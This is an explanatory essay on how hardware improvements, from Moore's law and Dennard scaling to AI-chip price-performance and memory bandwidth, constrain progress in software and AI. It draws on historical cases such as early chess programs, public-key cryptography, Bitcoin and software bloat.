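# How hardware improvements constrain progress in software and AI systems

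## What counts as hardware, software and progress in each

Computer hardware consists of physical parts: the chips that calculate, the memory that holds data, and the wires and networks that connect them. Software is the instructions that hardware carries out, such as an operating system, a game or a chatbot. Both have improved enormously since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s. Because they improved together, it is hard to tell how much of what computers can do now comes from better hardware and how much from better software. The question has become more important with the rise of artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers buy hundreds of thousands of chips.

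Answering it takes a small vocabulary, and some care to keep better chips apart from more chips.

### Calculation, memory and the traffic between them

A processor is a chip that carries out a program's instructions, most of which are simple arithmetic or comparisons. Memory holds the program and its data, usually on a separate chip, so each number has to travel from memory to the processor and the result has to travel back. Processors also have a small, fast memory of their own, called the cache, but it holds only a fraction of a large program's data.

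Calculation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measures the amount of calculation, while FLOP/s measures how many operations are done per second. "Compute" is the general word for the amount of calculation available or used.

A program may run slowly, or not at all, if the hardware has too little calculation speed, memory or bandwidth, which is the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can run into all three limits. A language model consists mainly of billions of stored numbers, called weights, which the processor multiplies and adds to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

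The simplest limit is whether a model fits in a chip's memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the weights of GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight model from 2020, at 350 gigabytes. A model also keeps a running record of the text so far. For the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, that record would take 43 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, on top of 140 gigabytes of weights. If the weights and the record do not fit on one chip, engineers have to spread them over several, however fast the processor is.

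Whether calculation or bandwidth sets the speed depends on how many FLOP the program performs for each byte it fetches from memory, a ratio that engineers call arithmetic intensity. The "roofline" formula gives the highest speed a program can reach:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a processor with a peak of one trillion FLOP/s and a memory that delivers 50 billion bytes a second. At peak speed, the processor does 20 FLOP in the time the memory takes to deliver one byte. A program that does fewer than 20 FLOP per byte leaves the processor partly idle.

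The smallest Llama 3 model has 16 gigabytes of weights. To write one token on that machine, the processor reads each two-byte weight once and does about two FLOP with it, or one FLOP per byte. The arithmetic takes about 0.016 seconds and reading the weights takes 0.32 seconds. The processor is therefore idle 95 per cent of the time, and one with ten times the FLOP/s would write no faster. When the model reads the user's prompt, it processes the whole prompt at once and uses each weight many times per fetch, so calculation speed is usually the limit.

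*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on an Intel server processor. The study compared the run times of BERT-Base, which processes a whole text in one pass, and GPT-2, which generates text token by token. The two models have nearly the same configuration and need about the same number of FLOP, yet GPT-2 took much longer. The test handled one text at a time. The gap should narrow when the processor handles many texts at once, because it can then reuse the weights.

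The problem has grown over 20 years as, by the same group's figures, the peak FLOP/s of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips rose 30-fold. Moving data also uses a lot of energy. Fetching 64 bits from separate memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, according to Patel and Singh, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. AI chips therefore come with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed next to the processor.

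Peak FLOP/s is thus an upper limit. To estimate how large a machine a training run needs, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assume in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the run achieves 40 per cent of the peak.

### Algorithms, and what AI developers use compute for

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for getting a result. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program can check the entries one by one, which may take a million comparisons. On the same machine, it can instead check the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes about 20. Algorithmic progress means improvements like this, which reach the same result with less compute.

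AI developers use training compute to produce a final model by adjusting its weights over huge amounts of data. They use experiment compute to test ideas during development, including ones that fail, and inference compute to run the finished model for users. Published training figures usually leave out experiments, and the difference may be large. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned AI supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest final training runs required, which leaves substantial capacity for other work.

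Inference compute can affect how well a finished model performs, as well as how many customers it can serve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers improved results in mathematics, software engineering and science by letting models use more compute to work through intermediate steps before they answer.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

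Processors and memory chips consist of transistors, tiny electrical switches on a slab of silicon. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then a research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out that components became cheaper as manufacturers put more of them on each chip, and predicted that the number per chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised the interval to two years. This two-year doubling, called Moore's law, compounds to about a thousandfold increase in 20 years. Physics World calls it partly a description of the past and partly a roadmap that the industry imposed on itself, though no physical principle requires it.

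More transistors do not by themselves make a faster computer. The speed came from a second pattern, which Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out in 1974 and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains in detail. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4, a typical step between generations, and lowers the voltage by the same factor.

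- Each transistor takes half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
- Each switches 1.4 times as fast.
- The energy per switch depends on the capacitance (how much charge the wiring holds) times the square of the voltage. It therefore falls by 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7.

A chip's power use is proportional to the number of transistors times their speed times the energy per switch. With twice as many transistors, 1.4 times the speed and 1/2.7 of the energy per switch, power use stays about the same (2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 1). A chip of the same size could therefore do 2.7 times the work on the same electricity and give off no more heat.

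This depended on lowering the voltage each time, which eventually became impossible. A transistor is never perfectly off, because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get past the barrier that should stop them. This leak grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers take off the threshold voltage, the level at which the transistor switches on. When the threshold was around 800 millivolts, the leak did not matter. By the 90-nanometre generation, in chips of about 2004, it was adding noticeably to total power. Designers nearly stopped lowering the threshold, and to keep the transistors fast they had to hold up the supply voltage as well.

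With the voltage stuck, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4. At full speed, the new chip therefore draws 2 × 1.4 ÷ 1.4 = 2 times the power of the old one. To stay within the old power budget, it can run only half its transistors at that speed, so the gain is 1.4-fold instead of the earlier 2.7-fold.

Besides leakage, designers in the 1990s had added to the problem by raising clock speeds (the rate at which a processor steps through its work) faster than better transistors alone would have allowed. Processors were already close to 130 watts, roughly the most that air cooling can remove. Both problems became acute between about 2004 and 2006, but Dennard scaling ended gradually, and small improvements in power use continued for some years after.

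### Many cores and specialised chips

Adding more transistors to a single processor had become an inefficient way to improve performance. The National Research Council compares Intel's Pentium 4 with its older i486. After adjusting for better manufacturing, the newer design was about six times as fast but used 23 times the power, so each instruction took about four times the energy. Several simpler processors, or cores, on one chip do more work per watt, and the industry adopted this design from about 2004. Extra cores help only where programmers can divide a task into parts that run at the same time.

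A general-purpose processor (CPU) uses much of its area for cache and for machinery that runs varied instructions quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a specialised chip first developed to draw images, uses most of its area for arithmetic units that do the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits AI very well, because training and running models largely consists of multiplying big tables of numbers. Gholami and colleagues put the peak FLOP/s of CPUs at about a tenth of that of AI chips, though CPUs do better on work limited by bandwidth.

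Lower-precision arithmetic brought another gain. AI models tolerate rounding, so chips could move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, a change that Gholami and colleagues link to a more than tenfold rise in compute capability. Developers have since moved to 8 bits and, for some uses, to 4. Few bits are left to cut, so this source of progress will probably run out sooner than the others.

### Moore's law in 2026

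Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly and at rising cost. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most leading AI chips, began mass production of its "2-nanometre" process (a trade name, not a measurement) in the last quarter of 2025, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Its successor, A14, is due in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives A14 a transistor density 1.2 times that of the 2-nanometre process, whereas the old pace would have at least doubled density over the same interval. A16, a process for data-centre chips due to enter volume production in 2027, is 1.07 to 1.10 times as dense as a current version of the 2-nanometre process. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements in scaling, power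 and cost have "slowed to a crawl" just as demand for chips booms.

The change in cost may be more serious, since Moore's 1965 argument was about cost. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on TSMC's older N5 process and will cost around $11 on A16. These figures come from a consultancy's private model, and Bajarin is more confident about the rise than about the exact amounts. Hutcheson (2025), who had championed Moore's law for four decades, declares it dead in *Moore's law is dead. Long live Moore's law* because the cost of a given area of silicon is rising faster than density. Manufacturers can still fit more transistors by making chips bigger, but that does not make each transistor cheaper. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, had already concluded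 that silicon transistors could not get much smaller, and recommended looking for speed in software, algorithms and chip design.

Yet AI chips are still improving on the measure buyers care about, price-performance, which is how much calculation a dollar of hardware buys. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that it has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Epoch AI calculates price-performance by dividing the combined peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by inflation-adjusted spending on them. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of its P100 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Price-performance has grown in jumps, staying nearly flat until mid-2024 and then about doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

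A FLOP can get cheaper while a transistor gets more expensive, partly because better design gets more calculation out of each transistor. Timing also matters, because Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, too early to show the break in cost that Bajarin places at the 2-nanometre process and A16. If he is right, the fall in cost per FLOP may still slow somewhat. The series also uses peak performance figures from specification sheets, which don't account for bandwidth.

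### Better chips and more chips

Hardware progress means machines that provide more calculation, memory or data movement per dollar or per watt. Compute growth is the rise in total calculation used, whether it comes from better chips, more chips or longer use. A firm that buys more of the same chips can therefore increase its compute without any hardware progress.

The firm owns 1,000 AI chips and wants ten times the compute. In March 2025, Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. That comes to $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At those rates, the firm's machine cost $35 million and draws 1.5 megawatts.

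The firm can buy 9,000 more chips for another $315 million, which brings the machine's power draw to 15 megawatts. How long this takes depends on how quickly the firm can get the chips, the building and the electricity. Even a one-gigawatt data centre, far larger than this firm needs, takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI.

It can instead keep its old chips until $35 million buys ten times as much computing power, which takes just under six years at 49 per cent a year. Energy efficiency has improved a little more slowly, by roughly 40 per cent a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the new machine would draw about 2 megawatts.

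| | Buy ten times as many chips | Wait for chips ten times as good |
|---|---|---|
| New spending on hardware | $315 million | $35 million |
| Power afterwards | 15 megawatts | about 2 megawatts |
| Time | months to about two years | just under six years |

The firm that buys now also has several years' use of the larger machine before the firm that waits catches up. The early buyer's gain on a single task may be less than tenfold, because 10,000 chips have to exchange data over links much slower than the chips. It pays nine times as much for the head start and has a larger electricity bill every year.

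AI developers use more chips and better chips at the same time. Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they opened, between 2019 and early 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, the product of 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the speed per chip. The faster chips also cost more and used more power. Hardware cost per system grew 1.9-fold a year and power 2.0-fold, while performance per watt improved only 1.34-fold. Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives growth of about 1.3-fold a year in performance per dollar. On these numbers, roughly 70 per cent of the growth in performance, on a logarithmic scale, came from spending more money and 30 per cent from better hardware. This split is rough because the cost estimates can be off by a factor of three for a single system.

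## What it means to say that hardware sets the pace

The claim that hardware sets the pace of software can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often proves little about the others.

- The feasibility claim is that hardware decides whether a program can run at all. A program is infeasible if no existing machine can hold it in memory, or finish it while the answer is still of use.
- The cost claim is that hardware decides what a program costs to offer. The program runs, but the machines it needs may cost more than its users will pay.
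- The testing claim is that hardware decides how fast developers can try out new methods, because they have to wait for each trial to finish.
- The selection claim is that hardware decides which ideas look good. Developers judge a method on the machines they have, and might rank the same methods differently on other machines.

The National Research Council wrote in 2011 that an application may be impractical, or not run at all, on a machine one-tenth as fast as the one it was designed for.

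Early chess programs show that hardware can limit which ideas are feasible without determining which ones seem worth pursuing. In 1948 Alan Turing and David Champernowne worked out Turochamp, a program that considered every legal move and every reply and scored each resulting position. Turing tried to get it running on the Ferranti Mark 1, an early computer in Manchester, but failed because the method was too complex for the machine. In 1952 he played a game against the computer scientist Alick Glennie by following the program's rules with pencil and paper. Turing didn't need a machine to see that the idea was worth pursuing. The Ferranti Mark 1 could also run a simpler chess program. In November 1951 Dietrich Prinz had one working on it that looked only for a checkmate in two moves.

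Ten years later, the obstacle was testing. Between 1959 and 1962, a group of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a chess program for the IBM 7090, using whatever computer time they could scavenge. The program ran and cost them little, but each move took 5 to 20 minutes, so one side's moves in a 40-move game would take about 3 to 13 hours. By the time the students graduated, the program had played only parts of four games.

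Cost held back Visi On, which VisiCorp released in December 1983 as the first graphical interface, with windows and a mouse, for the IBM PC. It worked, and it influenced later products such as Windows, but it never became popular because it needed a more powerful computer than most PC owners had. Cost can also be the obstacle when testing is easy, since a firm can try a new feature on 1,000 users for about a thousandth of what it would cost to offer it to a million.

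Selection is the hardest of the four to observe, because nobody keeps a record of ideas that looked bad. In the search example from the previous section, checking every name in a list of ten takes at most ten comparisons and repeatedly halving the list takes about four, so the cleverer method is hardly worth writing. The difference is large only in long lists, so a programmer whose machine could hold only short ones would have had little reason to prefer it. The best-known case of selection is neural networks, which many researchers neglected until they could train them on GPUs.

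Feasibility is partly a question of cost, because a buyer without a fast machine can in principle buy many slow ones. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates what the roughly 10²⁶ FLOP behind a current AI model would have required on the best machines of earlier times. ENIAC, the American army's electronic computer of 1946, managed about 500 FLOP/s, so one machine would have needed some six quadrillion years. Buying enough of them would have cost about $9 billion trillion in today's money, or 70 million times current world output. By 2012 the obstacle was budget rather than physical possibility, since the same calculation gives $12 billion on that year's leading supercomputer. On chips rented in 2026, it gives $105 million. These estimates are very rough and leave out the costs of data and of inventing the methods. The post also gives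 the fall in cost from 1946 to 2012 as 719 trillion-fold, but its dollar figures imply about 750 billion-fold.

### The binding constraint

An input is the binding constraint if adding more of it, with everything else fixed, would speed things up now, while adding more of any other input would do little. An input can be necessary without being binding. Every program needs a processor, memory, electricity and someone to write it, but usually only one of these holds it back at a given moment.

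MIT FutureTech argues that hardware efficiency was the binding constraint on AI for 70 years. It lists four inputs to AI: ideas, data, efficient hardware and money to buy that hardware. Its main evidence is that the ideas came early. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 how to predict the next piece of an English text from the preceding ones, and Frank Rosenblatt described an artificial neuron in 1957 and discussed networks with many layers by 1962. More money could not have made up for the inefficient machines, as the ENIAC figure shows.

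This is persuasive for 1946 but less so for 2012. By then a large government could have spent $12 billion on machines, but that would not have produced a current model that year, because the training methods such a model depends on had not yet been developed. The paper's reply is that more compute would have brought the missing ideas sooner, by showing researchers which directions worked. That may well be right, but it is an argument about testing and selecting ideas rather than about feasibility. It also makes the answer depend on the period considered, since extra compute that achieves nothing within a year may bring results over ten.

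### Three models of output

Disagreements about hardware and software often come down to different pictures of how the two combine. Let H stand for the level of hardware and S for the level of software. Three simple models of output are:

output = the smaller of H and S

output = H × S

output = H + S

Suppose that H is 2 and S is 10, in arbitrary units.

| | Smaller of the two | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
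| At the start | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Hardware doubles (H = 4) | 4 | 40 | 14 |
| Software doubles (S = 20) | 2 | 40 | 22 |
| Hardware improves tenfold (H = 20) | 10 | 200 | 30 |

In the first column, hardware literally sets the pace. Doubling it doubles output, and no improvement in software raises it. Once hardware reaches the level of software, software becomes the binding constraint, so a tenfold improvement in hardware raises output only fivefold. The roofline formula in the previous section has this form, with calculation speed and memory traffic as the two inputs, and so does the condition that a program must fit in memory.

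Software can limit progress even when hardware improves. When IBM's personal computer came out, VisiCorp sold a version of its spreadsheet, VisiCalc, that was nearly a direct copy of the one for older, much weaker machines. Spreadsheet users gained little from the better hardware until January 1983, when Lotus released 1-2-3, a rival program that took advantage of it.

A computer's speed on a fixed task is the product of hardware speed and software efficiency. Searches per second, for example, equal the computer's comparisons per second divided by the comparisons each search needs. At a billion comparisons per second, a machine that checks a million entries one by one completes 1,000 searches a second, and one that repeatedly halves the list completes 50 million. Doubling the machine's speed doubles either figure. Neither hardware nor software is a bottleneck in this model, because a given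 percentage improvement in one raises output by the same percentage whatever the state of the other. If price-performance grows by 49 per cent a year, as Epoch AI found, and better methods double the results per FLOP each year, then results per dollar grow 2.98-fold a year, and they would still double each year if chips stopped improving.

The sum treats hardware and software as interchangeable. A company that needs ten more servers can buy them, or it can pay programmers to tighten the code until the existing servers can do the extra work. That is a fair description over a small range, but the sum also gives an output of 10 with no hardware at all, and no program can run without hardware. Between these cases, it predicts that improving the weaker input hardly matters, the opposite of the smaller-of-the-two model's prediction. Economists treat all three models as special cases of one formula,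 which ranges from complements (inputs worth little without each other) to substitutes (inputs that can replace each other).

Asking what share of progress came from hardware assumes that output is roughly the product of its inputs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each input gets a definite share, as in the 70 to 30 split between spending and better hardware for AI supercomputers. If output instead depends only on the smaller of the two inputs, each gain belongs entirely to whichever input was limiting output at the time.

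### Sorting software by when it appeared

One way to find out which model fits is to look at history. In 2010 a participant in LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, asked whether anyone could name a computer technology that people developed only once the processing power it needed had become insignificant. Another participant replied by sorting software into three groups:

- Early software, which people conceived while the machines for it did not exist or cost too much. Turing's chess program is the example.
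- Prompt software, which appeared very soon after the machines became cheap enough. The examples are the first spreadsheets and web browsers.
- Late software, for which cheap enough machines had existed for a long time before anyone thought of it.

I could not think of any software that appeared long after hardware could run it. If there is none, programmers use up new hardware about as fast as engineers supply it, as we would expect from the claims about feasibility and cost. If ideas were the binding constraint, such late software should be common.

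A few weeks later Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010) divided inventions of every kind in much the same way and did offer late examples, among them experimental economics, which Adam Smith could have invented but which took off only in the 1960s. The economics blog returned to the subject after the writer Brian Potter used Anthropic's Claude model to estimate when each of a long list of inventions first became possible. Its *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight needed a light, powerful engine, which existed from about 1880, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The stethoscope and general anaesthesia, by contrast, came very late. By Potter's count, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, 107 of 166 inventions (64 per cent) appeared within 50 years of their earliest plausible date. That is reassuring about inventions in general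 but almost useless for software, where 50 years covers most of the subject's history and a ten-year delay would be long.

It can also be unclear whether software appeared as soon as hardware allowed. Mosaic, the browser that made the Web popular in the 1990s, appeared promptly if one counts from affordable home computers. But *The Most Important Software Innovations* (Wheeler, 2001) traces linked documents to a 1945 article and their first public demonstration, along with the mouse and windows, to 1968. By those dates, the browser was early. On LessWrong, one participant suggested that emulators, programs that let one computer imitate another, were late, since people wrote them for computers far more powerful than the old game consoles they imitated. Another replied that imitation is so slow that the first emulators could barely run some of the games.

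A larger problem is that nobody can identify late software until someone invents it. Today's computers can presumably run useful programs that no one has thought of, and any list made today will leave them out. An empty third group is therefore weak evidence that ideas are plentiful.

### Candidates for late software

The idea of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, is as old as computers, but programmers took 16 years to get it right. Donald Knuth noted that the first version appeared in print in 1946 and the first without errors in 1962.

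Weblogs are a better case of software arriving later than the technology allowed. Gwern (2011), in *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better*, quotes the writer Clay Shirky, who said that every piece of technology needed for weblogs existed the day Mosaic gained the ability to send forms. People built personal home pages instead. Shirky explained, "We didn't know what we were doing." The delay was only a few years, though. The idea also needed no great insight, which counts against the assumption on LessWrong that late software is a sign of an extraordinary breakthrough.

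Public-key cryptography seems to have been practical on large computers of the 1960s, before it was published. It lets strangers exchange secret messages: each person publishes a key that locks messages and keeps private the key that unlocks them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and the RSA method followed in 1978. RSA works by multiplying very large numbers and keeping remainders. With a 512-bit key, unlocking a message takes about 770 of these multiplications, which a 16-bit machine has to break into roughly 1.6 million small ones. Large computers of the 1960s could do 100,000 small multiplications a second, so unlocking would have taken 16 seconds. That is tolerable if RSA is used only to send the key for an ordinary cipher, which then encrypts the message itself. Shorter keys would have been faster, and opponents' slow computers would have made them harder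 to break than they are now.

So the hardware was probably ready about ten years before the idea became public. Part of the gap was due to secrecy. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) describes how James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, drew on a wartime idea from Bell Telephone Laboratories, in which the receiver of a call masks it with noise and then subtracts the noise. Ellis had the principle in 1970 and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a form of RSA in 1973, according to *NSAM 160*, a web page on the subject's early history. Outside the agencies, Communications of the ACM's *Q&A* with Diffie and Hellman recounts that colleagues warned the two men against a field that the US government dominated. There was also little demand, since few people had computers on a shared network. Public-key cryptography came somewhat late for governments,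 but before ordinary users had computers that could run it.

The best candidate is Bitcoin, the digital currency that someone using the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto proposed in 2008. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, dates hash trees (a way of checking large records) to 1979, public-key cryptography to about 1980, cryptographic timestamps to 1991, proof-of-work (puzzles that require computation to solve) to 1992–1993, and the SHA-256 function to 2001. All of these parts existed at least seven years before the proposal.

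Slow processors would not have prevented an earlier Bitcoin, because the network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however fast the machines are. Storage is a more serious concern. Nakamoto calculated that the block headers, at 80 bytes each, take up 4.2 megabytes a year, which was trivial in 2008. Gwern argues that designers in the 1990s could have halved this by making a block every 20 minutes, and could have left the full record to specialist firms. Blockworks' *Why Bitcoin may not have been possible in the ’90s* suggests instead that memory, disk speed or dial-up connections may have ruled it out. The headers are only a small part of the traffic, so dial-up might have been an obstacle to a network of ordinary users. That objection is weaker by about 2001, and the remaining delay is hard to blame on hardware.

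Gwern attributes Bitcoin's late arrival to taste, since cryptographers prefer elegant systems and Bitcoin wastes computing power by design. Nick Szabo and Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, who had both worked on digital money, object that its central idea was a real advance that only looks obvious in hindsight. One of them had been trying to invent such a system, off and on, for 15 years. In both explanations, the binding constraint was people's tastes or ideas rather than hardware.

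Unlike early software, late software first appears when powerful machines are already common, so it can spread or grow quickly. In a blog comment, Anders3 (2010) calls this situation a "hardware overhang" and considers it a danger for AI. If a missing insight delays AI, fast computers will already be widespread when someone finds it, whereas a delay caused by hardware would leave people more time to prepare.

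### Modern computers in 1970

The participant who sorted software into the three groups also proposed a thought experiment. If a miracle in 1970 had made computers as cheap, powerful, compact and easy to connect as those of 2010, what software of 2010 would people still have lacked in 1980? The participant implied that the answer was "very little" and concluded that software had achieved embarrassingly little for the talent that went into it.

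Wheeler's list supports part of this. It excludes hardware advances and counts only new ideas that became widely used. About 50 of its roughly 60 entries date from 1980 or earlier. By 1970 people already had compilers, the mouse, windows, packet-switched networks, object-oriented programming and the relational model behind most databases. In 2009 Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, asked programmers a similar question in *Significant new inventions in computing since 1980*. They proposed desktop publishing, colour screens and tagging, but Kay answered that Xerox's research centre had the first two in the 1970s and that Douglas Engelbart had worked on something like tagging by 1972. The Web, BitTorrent and a method compilers use to work out data types were stronger candidates.

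Faster hardware would not have brought forward all of the dozen later entries on Wheeler's list. The Web probably would have come early, since its parts existed by 1970 and millions of connected computers would have given people a reason to combine them. Wheeler concedes that MapReduce, Google's 2004 method for spreading work over thousands of machines, may owe its importance to cheap parallel computers. Other entries, such as design patterns and refactoring, which are ways to organise and tidy large programs, grew out of years of experience with programs that had become hard to manage. Faster machines might have shortened the time needed to gain that experience, but they could hardly have replaced it.

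Finished products would have lagged much further behind than ideas. One participant on LessWrong pointed out, half-jokingly, that the real world would at least have more video games. Games, like operating systems and business software, take many people a long time to write, and there would have been no extra programmers after the miracle. Users would have needed time too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that software takes 20 years or more to spread, even though copies cost nothing, because people wait to see how it works for others and dislike changing their habits. Modern language models would have been the furthest away, because they learn from text that hundreds of millions of people took decades to write and put online.

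By 1980, then, there would probably be most of the ideas, some of the products and few of the users. The smaller-of-the-two model explains the ideas fairly well, with hardware as the smaller input. For products and adoption, labour and time become the limits as soon as the miracle removes the limit on hardware.

### Freezing hardware today

Suppose instead that chips stop improving in 2026 but factories keep making them. Compute would still grow. If the largest AI supercomputers kept adding chips at the pace that Pilz and colleagues found, their performance would rise 110-fold in ten years, compared with nearly 10,000-fold if the chips also kept getting faster. But a machine with 110 times the chips that Colossus had in March 2025 would cost about $770 billion and draw 33 gigawatts, so purchases would almost certainly slow well before machines reached that size.

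In a stricter freeze, the world's stock of computers also stops growing. Under the smaller-of-the-two model, software limited by hardware would stop improving at once, while other software would keep improving until it reached the hardware limit. Under the product model, all software would keep improving at the rate at which its methods improve, although that rate might fall if testing new methods takes more and more compute.

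One rough way to check whether hardware sets the pace is to look at what happened to software while hardware was improving. Alarming Development, a blog about programming, argues that progress in software technology largely stalled around 1996. It lists Unix, C, SQL, the Web, Python and Java among the technologies that existed by then, and describes later tools such as Rails and Docker as useful improvements on old foundations. Computers became vastly faster after 1996. If the argument is right, hardware was not what limited programming tools, and freezing it would do them little harm. The list leaves out machine learning, however, where faster computers had a very different effect, so the answer probably differs between kinds of software.

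### What else has to be in place

The general claim that hardware sets the pace rests on several premises, each open to objection.

The claim that hardware sets the pace assumes that good ideas already exist or come soon after the hardware does. The history of chess supports this assumption, but Bitcoin is evidence against it. Evidence about ideas that nobody has had yet is necessarily missing.

The timing test assumes that people would have wanted the software earlier. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* lists a market, alongside technical possibility, as a condition for any invention. A program may appear just after cheap hardware because the hardware brought customers, even though older machines could have run it. This weakens the second group in the test as evidence, since spreadsheets may have arrived soon after personal computers because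 small businesses had begun to own computers.

The claim that hardware held an invention back assumes that nothing else was missing. An instant messenger needs almost no calculation, but it is useless until the user's friends are online. Search engines need pages to search, and file-sharing needs many home connections that stay open. These things depend partly on cheap hardware, as MIT FutureTech says of the text on the internet, so a defender of the claim can count them as delayed effects of it. But cables, habits and accumulated writing also take time and money of their own, and a faster processor does not supply them. The Roots of Progress says that anyone who claims an invention could have come earlier must rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the obstacle. Anyone who claims that hardware alone held it back ought to rule out other obstacles just as thoroughly.

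Finally, the claim assumes that influence runs from hardware to software, but the spreadsheet program VisiCalc also influenced hardware. It came out for the Apple II in October 1979, sold more than 700,000 copies in six years, and gave businesses a reason to buy a machine that had mostly interested hobbyists. Its success helped prompt IBM to introduce its own personal computer in 1981.

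## How ordinary software used up faster chips

From the 1970s until about 2004, the speed of a single processor grew by 40 to 50 per cent a year. Programs got faster without any changes to their code, yet people in 2004 still waited for their computers. In *Spending Moore's Dividend* (2008), James Larus, then at Microsoft Research, tried to work out what had used up the extra speed. He revised the report as a magazine article with the same title in 2009. His "dividend" is the total gain in speed from smaller transistors, higher clock speeds and better processor designs.

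### A cycle of faster chips and slower code

Larus describes a cycle with five steps:

1. Faster processors allow software companies to add features to their programs.
2. Programs with more features need larger teams of programmers.
3. Large teams need higher-level languages and ready-made libraries of code, which spare the programmer the details of the machine.
4. These languages and libraries make programs slower, partly because general-purpose code does work that a particular program doesn't need.
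5. Customers with larger and slower programs want faster processors.

The cycle also depended on expectations. Programmers knew the next generation of processors would be much faster, so a company could release a slow program and rely on its customers' next computers to run it well.

Larus warns that nobody systematically measured how software's use of resources changed, and he calls his own explanations hypotheses. His best case is the Windows print spooler, the program that prepares documents and sends them to the printer. In 2008 its design was still similar to that of Windows 95, so one might have expected it to run about 50 times faster on newer machines. Oliver Foehr, a developer at Microsoft, estimated why it did not:

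- New code, mainly for security and notifications, slowed it by a factor of 1.5 to 4.
- Printer drivers did more, such as managing colour, which cost another factor of 2.
- A page at 300 dots per inch in black and white took 1 megabyte. At 600 dots per inch in full colour it took 96 megabytes.
- Memory had not kept up with processors, and the spooler used large colour tables that made poor use of the cache.

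These factors can't simply be multiplied, since only part of the work grows with image size. But image size alone grew by a larger factor than processor speed, so much of the gain in speed evidently went into better-looking pages.

Screens changed in the same way. The original IBM PC showed 25 lines of 80 characters and had 4 kilobytes of video memory. A cheap computer of 2008 had a screen of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels and used 32 bits per pixel, or 5.2 megabytes in all. Showing the same 25 lines of text on that screen means filling about 1,300 times as much memory.

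Larus also measured how much computation it took to display the words "Hello World". In C++, a pop-up window took 20.7 times as much computation as plain text in a console. In C#, a newer language that manages memory for the programmer, it took 30.6 times as much. The choice of language mattered less, with C# taking 1.5 times as much computation as C++ for the console and 2.2 times as much for the window. Checks that catch certain memory errors, a common source of security holes, added only about 4.5 per cent to running time in Singularity, an experimental Microsoft operating system.

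Programmers also became less concerned with saving resources. Bill Gates once shortened a prompt in an early version of Basic from "READY" to "OK" to save a few bytes. By 2008, most programmers stopped tuning a program once it ran acceptably on an ordinary machine, even if further work might have halved its use of resources. Larus argues that this habit leaves many programs running close to the limits of the machines of their day, which helps ensure that each new release uses up all the gains from faster hardware. He does not estimate how much of the loss the habit explains.

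### Myhrvold's laws and Wirth's law

Programmers had joked about this for years. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, put it into four laws in a 1997 talk:

1. Software is a gas. Coding Horror's *Software*, a blog post on the talk, explains that it expands to fit its container.
2. Software grows until Moore's law limits it.
3. Software growth makes Moore's law possible, because it gives people a reason to buy new hardware.
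4. It is impossible to have enough, since people will always find new algorithms, uses and users.

Wirth's law, named after the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, is gloomier. It holds that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster.

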